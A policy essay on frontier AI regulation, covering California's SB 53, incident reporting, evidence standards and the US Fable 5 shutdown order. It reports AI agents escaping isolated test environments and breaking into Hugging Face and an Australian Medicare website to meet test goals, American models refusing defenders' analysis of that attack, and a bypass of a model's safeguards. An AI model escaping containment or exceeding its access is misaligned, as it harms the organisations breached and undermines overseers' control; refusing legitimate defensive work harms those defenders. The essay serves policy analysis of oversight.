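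It is worth asking the public directly, but the wording could sway their answers. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year amounts to about 1 in 125 over an 80-year life, and people may well accept the first figure and reject the second. A survey would have to show both, along with what people would give up for a stricter limit. Consulting people on bans may be easier than consulting them on probabilities. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that another British parliamentary committee wants to ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques, and to consult the public on the details.

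There are also good arguments against leaving the limit to ministers. They know less than the developers, and they may avoid naming a number because it would amount to saying how many deaths they would risk. A British limit also can't stop an attacker abroad from using a model that Britain keeps off its own market.

Countries can set different limits for nuclear power. International bodies write the general standards, national agencies choose the numbers, and the French limit is ten times stricter than the American one. This works partly because the regulator that sets the limit can also shut down the reactor. But people in the strictest country can download an open-weight model released legally in the most permissive one, so national limits on such models would protect people only if the main producing countries adopted similar ones. In its policy, Anthropic calls for countries to harmonise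 their rules. The Commons committee wants ministers to publish, within three months, their negotiating aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, but says that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

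## Deciding while the evidence is incomplete

Officials could set better limits if they waited for better evidence, but developers keep releasing models in the meantime. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma. Because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

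In 2023 the EU chose 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute as its threshold for identifying the most advanced models. Distillation and reasoning models have since made training compute a weaker indicator of what a model can do, but the threshold hasn't changed. Australia, on the other hand, had no rule requiring AI companies to promptly report when their agents broke into government websites, so ministers learned of a break-in more than two months after it happened.

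Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Legislators can amend a bad rule, although companies that have paid to comply with it may want to keep it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence, because developers hold much of the evidence and mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

### Whether rules should wait for evidence

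In 2025 Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, and other researchers argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that governments should base AI rules on scientific understanding rather than hype, but need not wait until the science is finished to act. They also wanted policy to produce evidence, for example by encouraging developers to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

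Earlier that year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a demand for evidence can become a reason never to act. If officials insist on a high standard of proof, they will neglect the harms that are hardest to study. Tobacco companies also used such demands to delay regulation in the 1960s, as did fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. Casper and colleagues concluded that the first aim of AI rules should be to find out about the risks, and listed 15 ways to do this, including registering models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

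Both papers recommend that governments collect far more evidence, but they differ mainly on how to interpret a lack of it. People who want policy to follow evidence see a harm with little evidence behind it as a weak basis for restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence may be missing because nobody was required to look for it.

The tobacco comparison fits AI only in part. By the mid-1960s, large studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and the companies were disputing those findings. No comparable research exists on AI-assisted epidemics. The closer parallel is that tobacco companies kept their own research private, as AI developers do with much of their testing.

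Singer and colleagues list break-ins by AI models among the risks that were hypothetical when California passed its law in 2025 and are now documented. Proof of that danger came in the summer of 2026, and the known damage was modest, partly by luck. Waiting for proof would be a terrible way to learn whether AI can help someone start an epidemic.

### California's "trust but verify"

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a group of experts advised California on what to do instead. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Because developers know most about their models, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, but they must disclose what they do and officials get ways to check. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, follows this approach. Brookings describes the law as choosing disclosure over restrictions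 on what models can do, in the belief that disclosure will supply the information later policy needs.

The disclosures concern catastrophic risk. The largest developers have to review their published safety frameworks at least once a year, and normally send the state summaries of internal risk every three months. Employees who raise concerns can sue if the company retaliates.

The duty to report "critical safety incidents" is the part of California's law most likely to give officials new information. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts: unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get round safety controls. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency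 Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

This law relies more visibly on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company is keeping its commitments. Officials would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

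Illinois has tried to fill this gap by requiring large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the company's own framework, a vague framework will be easy to pass. The audit's value depends equally on what the auditor can see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. A year is also a long time between audits in this industry. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models at one audit will handle tasks about ten times as long as those the best models could handle at the previous audit.

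California has begun to develop a pool of AI auditors. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Such standards are needed because, as in financial auditing, a firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset that client.

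Singer and colleagues judge California's law a critical first step. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with related bills in other states, including Michigan. Singer and colleagues see weaknesses in verification. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has yet to work out how to handle recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. The state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports so that the serious ones get attention.

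Some of the people behind that assessment now work for organisations it concerns. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen has moved to the California office that receives the incident reports. Their involvement in the field is also why they know it well, but readers should be aware of these moves.

### Agents that left their test environments

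Unreleased models gave the law its first serious test. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models and datasets, said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said the agent was its own. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing some of its most advanced models in what it called "a highly isolated environment". The agent escaped, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to meet the goal of its test.

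Ten days later, Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations.

The Australian case took the longest to become public. In June, as part of an internal test, OpenAI had an agent look online for information about public spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and viewed aggregate figures and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI noticed in August, while searching its records for misaligned behaviour, and told the government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts". The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the warning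 went to a generic email inbox that staff check once a day.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. OpenAI noticed the incident by the end of August at the latest. Counted from then, New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the warning forward by at least a week, while California's 15-day limit might not have brought it forward at all. Both limits start only when somebody notices the incident, and nobody did for about two months. To shorten that gap, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests or search the records soon afterwards.

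These incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably contain their own models during testing, but weaker evidence that only frontier models are dangerous in this way. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said that technology available well outside the leading laboratories could carry out breaches like the one at Hugging Face, and that Tolmo's own agents had already achieved similar results.

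The Hugging Face case also shows that safeguards can hinder defenders. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack, leading American models refused to process the data because their safeguards did not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The American safeguards had not stopped the attack itself, which came from inside a developer's own test.

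Rules on release would not have prevented any of this. SB 53 does cover activity inside the company, through the summaries of internal risk, but its definition of an incident fits these cases badly, since nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to convene national experts on strengthening the law. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that one proposal was to widen the definition of "critical safety incident" to include cases like the one at Hugging Face. The incidents that prompted the order became public because the companies involved announced them, and a less scrupulous company could have kept quiet.

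### How California, Australia and the EU responded

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, sets out California's recommendations, which keep the disclosure duties but depend much less on trust. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to show that they can shut a model down, and the state could order them to do so in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature has not enacted any of this, and Newsom's announcement is partly an attack on President Trump. Still, the state proposed to rewrite the law less than 11 months after it took effect, which is fast by legislative standards.

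Australia's ministers announced their plan for a regulator and mandatory duties on 10 November, along with 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare break-in, all of which the government accepted. The recommendations include considering compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents, which would cover events that injure nobody. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm. A company would be guilty if a model it developed did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Ordinary hacking law requires a person who meant to break in, so it fits an agent poorly.

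The review also recommended exploring limits on how officials can use what companies report. Piper Alderman notes that a parliamentary committee wanted stronger protections of this kind, and that the ministers' announcement didn't mention them. Without such protections, a company that faces heavy penalties for an incident has a reason not to look for one, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it went looking. But if reporting brought complete immunity, a careless developer could avoid penalties just by reporting its mistakes. Aviation has a workable compromise in which American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA generally escape penalties, while deliberate or criminal acts get no protection.

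Ministers have kept the full review secret, apparently for security reasons, so outsiders can read its recommendations but not the findings behind them. Australia is also examining its own role in the break-in. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government has ordered a stocktake of its systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that agents could exploit.

The EU already had rules in force, and the Commission's scientific panel has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models not yet on the market, so the developers can argue that it doesn't cover the escaped ones. The Commission can answer that a model that gets onto the internet and breaks into other companies' systems is no longer confined to research, but the definition refers to when a developer places a model on the market, not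 to where the model is. If the Commission loses that argument, only an amendment would bring such tests clearly under the Act.

### Executive Order 14409 and the Fable 5 shutdown

The US federal government has relied on officials' discretion instead. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. Under the framework, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. That part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

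The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could coach a novice through growing a virus but was a mediocre hacker would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself doesn't define a covered model, and that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if the review is too short to find the risks.

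On 12 June the Commerce Department acted without the benchmark or the framework, neither of which was due until August. Three days earlier Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which it built on its stronger Mythos 5 model and gave extra safeguards for public use. Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a way to bypass the safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. The department then used its export control powers to send Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

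The government has given little public explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, a senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the order was a last resort after officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. The worry was that people could bypass the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

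Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter contained no specific details and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find these flaws without a bypass. Before the launch, testers including the American government and Britain's AISI had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

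Commerce eased the order on 26 June by letting a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to deter security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. He said publicly that Commerce had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that suggests licensing, which the government had just ruled out. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that neither side explained what had changed technically.

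Next, on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of to everyone as it had planned. It said the government had asked for this, and that such limits "should not become the long-term default". Nobody had publicly alleged a flaw in GPT-5.6 when Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The voluntary framework was ready by early August, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

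### Checking the Fable 5 decision

Officials were worried about a cyberattack, but they never said publicly how large an attack or on whom. Under California's definition, the question would have been whether one incident could cause mass casualties or very large losses. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 letter cited only national security.

Officials had measured a single bypass, which proves that one exists but doesn't show how often the method works or how much of the model's ability it unlocks. Anthropic's claim that testers had found no broad method doesn't settle the matter, because the company expects someone to find one eventually. Officials also had no published severity threshold for judging whether the bypass was a bug to fix or an emergency.

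Anthropic assessed Fable 5's added risk by comparing it with rival models already on sale, which is the right baseline for a decision about one release. The order didn't apply to GPT-5.5, so if the two models could do the same things, it made nobody safer. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The best argument for the government is that safeguards kept Fable 5's users from something close to Mythos 5, and somebody had got past them within three days of the launch. Officials might reasonably have feared that a broader bypass would soon follow, but the public hasn't seen the evidence needed to judge whether that fear was justified.

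The cost is easier to estimate roughly. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI tools were worth about $172 billion a year to American users. If Fable 5 added 10% to that, an invented figure, losing it for 19 days cost them

$$\$172\text{ billion} \times 10\% \times \frac{19}{365} \approx \$0.9\text{ billion}$$

That leaves out users abroad and some of the cost to businesses. A sudden shutdown also does more damage than a delay of the same length, because customers have already built on the model. Hospitals and banks that used Fable 5 learned that they could lose a supplier within an evening. But Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. If the bypass had threatened attacks costing tens of billions of dollars, even a modest reduction in their probability would have justified the order. A 5% chance of preventing a $20 billion loss is worth $1 billion, slightly more than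 the estimated cost.

A few officials made the decision based on information from a company with its own commercial interests. They acted under a law that Congress wrote mainly for goods and technology leaving the country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that Fable 5's weights never left the United States, and that foreign users sent it requests over the internet. To apply export law, officials had to treat access to the model's abilities as the export, and it is unsettled whether the law supports that.

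The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the Fable 5 order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that nobody can tell whether it was legitimate. It also argues that the order made the "voluntary" framework compulsory in practice, since every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. OpenAI's quick agreement on GPT-5.6 fits that argument, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway.

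### What discretion needs in order to correct itself

Officials who act on judgement will sometimes be wrong, and secrecy makes it hard for them or anyone else to find out. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and asks for the ordinary procedures of regulation. The government would publish what triggers a review, set a time limit and let the release go ahead if the limit passes. It would give written reasons for its decisions and allow appeals to a different authority. Each year it would publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were.

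The usual objection to publishing the review criteria is that doing so would help attackers. De Mooy answers that the government has for decades published the key length above which export rules for encryption apply, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A developer could likewise know which hacking abilities would bring a review without seeing the test questions.

Releasing a model automatically when the deadline passes is more debatable. It stops officials from holding a model indefinitely by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency would let a dangerous model through. The Atlantic Council's proposal concerns models already on sale. Before ordering a shutdown, the government would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The time limit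 would have made no difference to Fable 5, which was back in 19 days, but the written finding would have required officials to say what harm they feared while the models were still off.

The Atlantic Council would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models, and would let Commerce's export control bureau act only on the center's written finding. That would put a technical judgement on record before the bureau acted. De Mooy reports that in June the administration instead told the center to stop publishing its assessments.

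Officials could also check their decisions afterwards. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. In June the government could have asked Anthropic to search the data from the three days before the shutdown for anybody using the bypass in a real attack, and published a summary. Finding no attacks in those three days would prove little about the following months. But if officials did this after every restriction, they would gradually learn whether they tend to act too soon or too late.

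### What "trust but verify" needs

California's approach is better at collecting evidence but weaker at acting on it. Officials can read every framework and incident report and still have no power to change anything. In that case, the demand for more evidence has become a reason to wait, as Casper and colleagues feared. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations.

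Legislators could reduce that risk by deciding in advance what evidence would bring in a stricter rule. For example, a law could set minimum containment standards that take effect automatically if agents from two different developers break out of test environments within a year. Developers would know about the standards beforehand, and legislators wouldn't have to hold a new vote in the middle of a lobbying campaign. The trigger would have to be something developers can't easily hide, which is another reason for outside monitoring.

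Reports also need to cover more than deaths and injuries, because near misses are far more common and offer most of the same lessons. Officials need enough staff to read the reports, and auditors need to see what METR had to leave out. If a company can redact the most informative evidence, the state should at least be able to read it in confidence. This carries some risk, because a state office holding secret details about frontier models would attract hackers. The Congressional Research Service gives the same warning about the federal review.

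If the legislature gives California the power to order emergency shutdowns, the state will need the same protections against abuse that critics want at the federal level. A governor could misuse that power as easily as a president could, and most of the companies it would apply to are based in California. But the state would already have years of published frameworks, audits and incident reports to judge an emergency against, and a company could cite the same documents to challenge an order in court.
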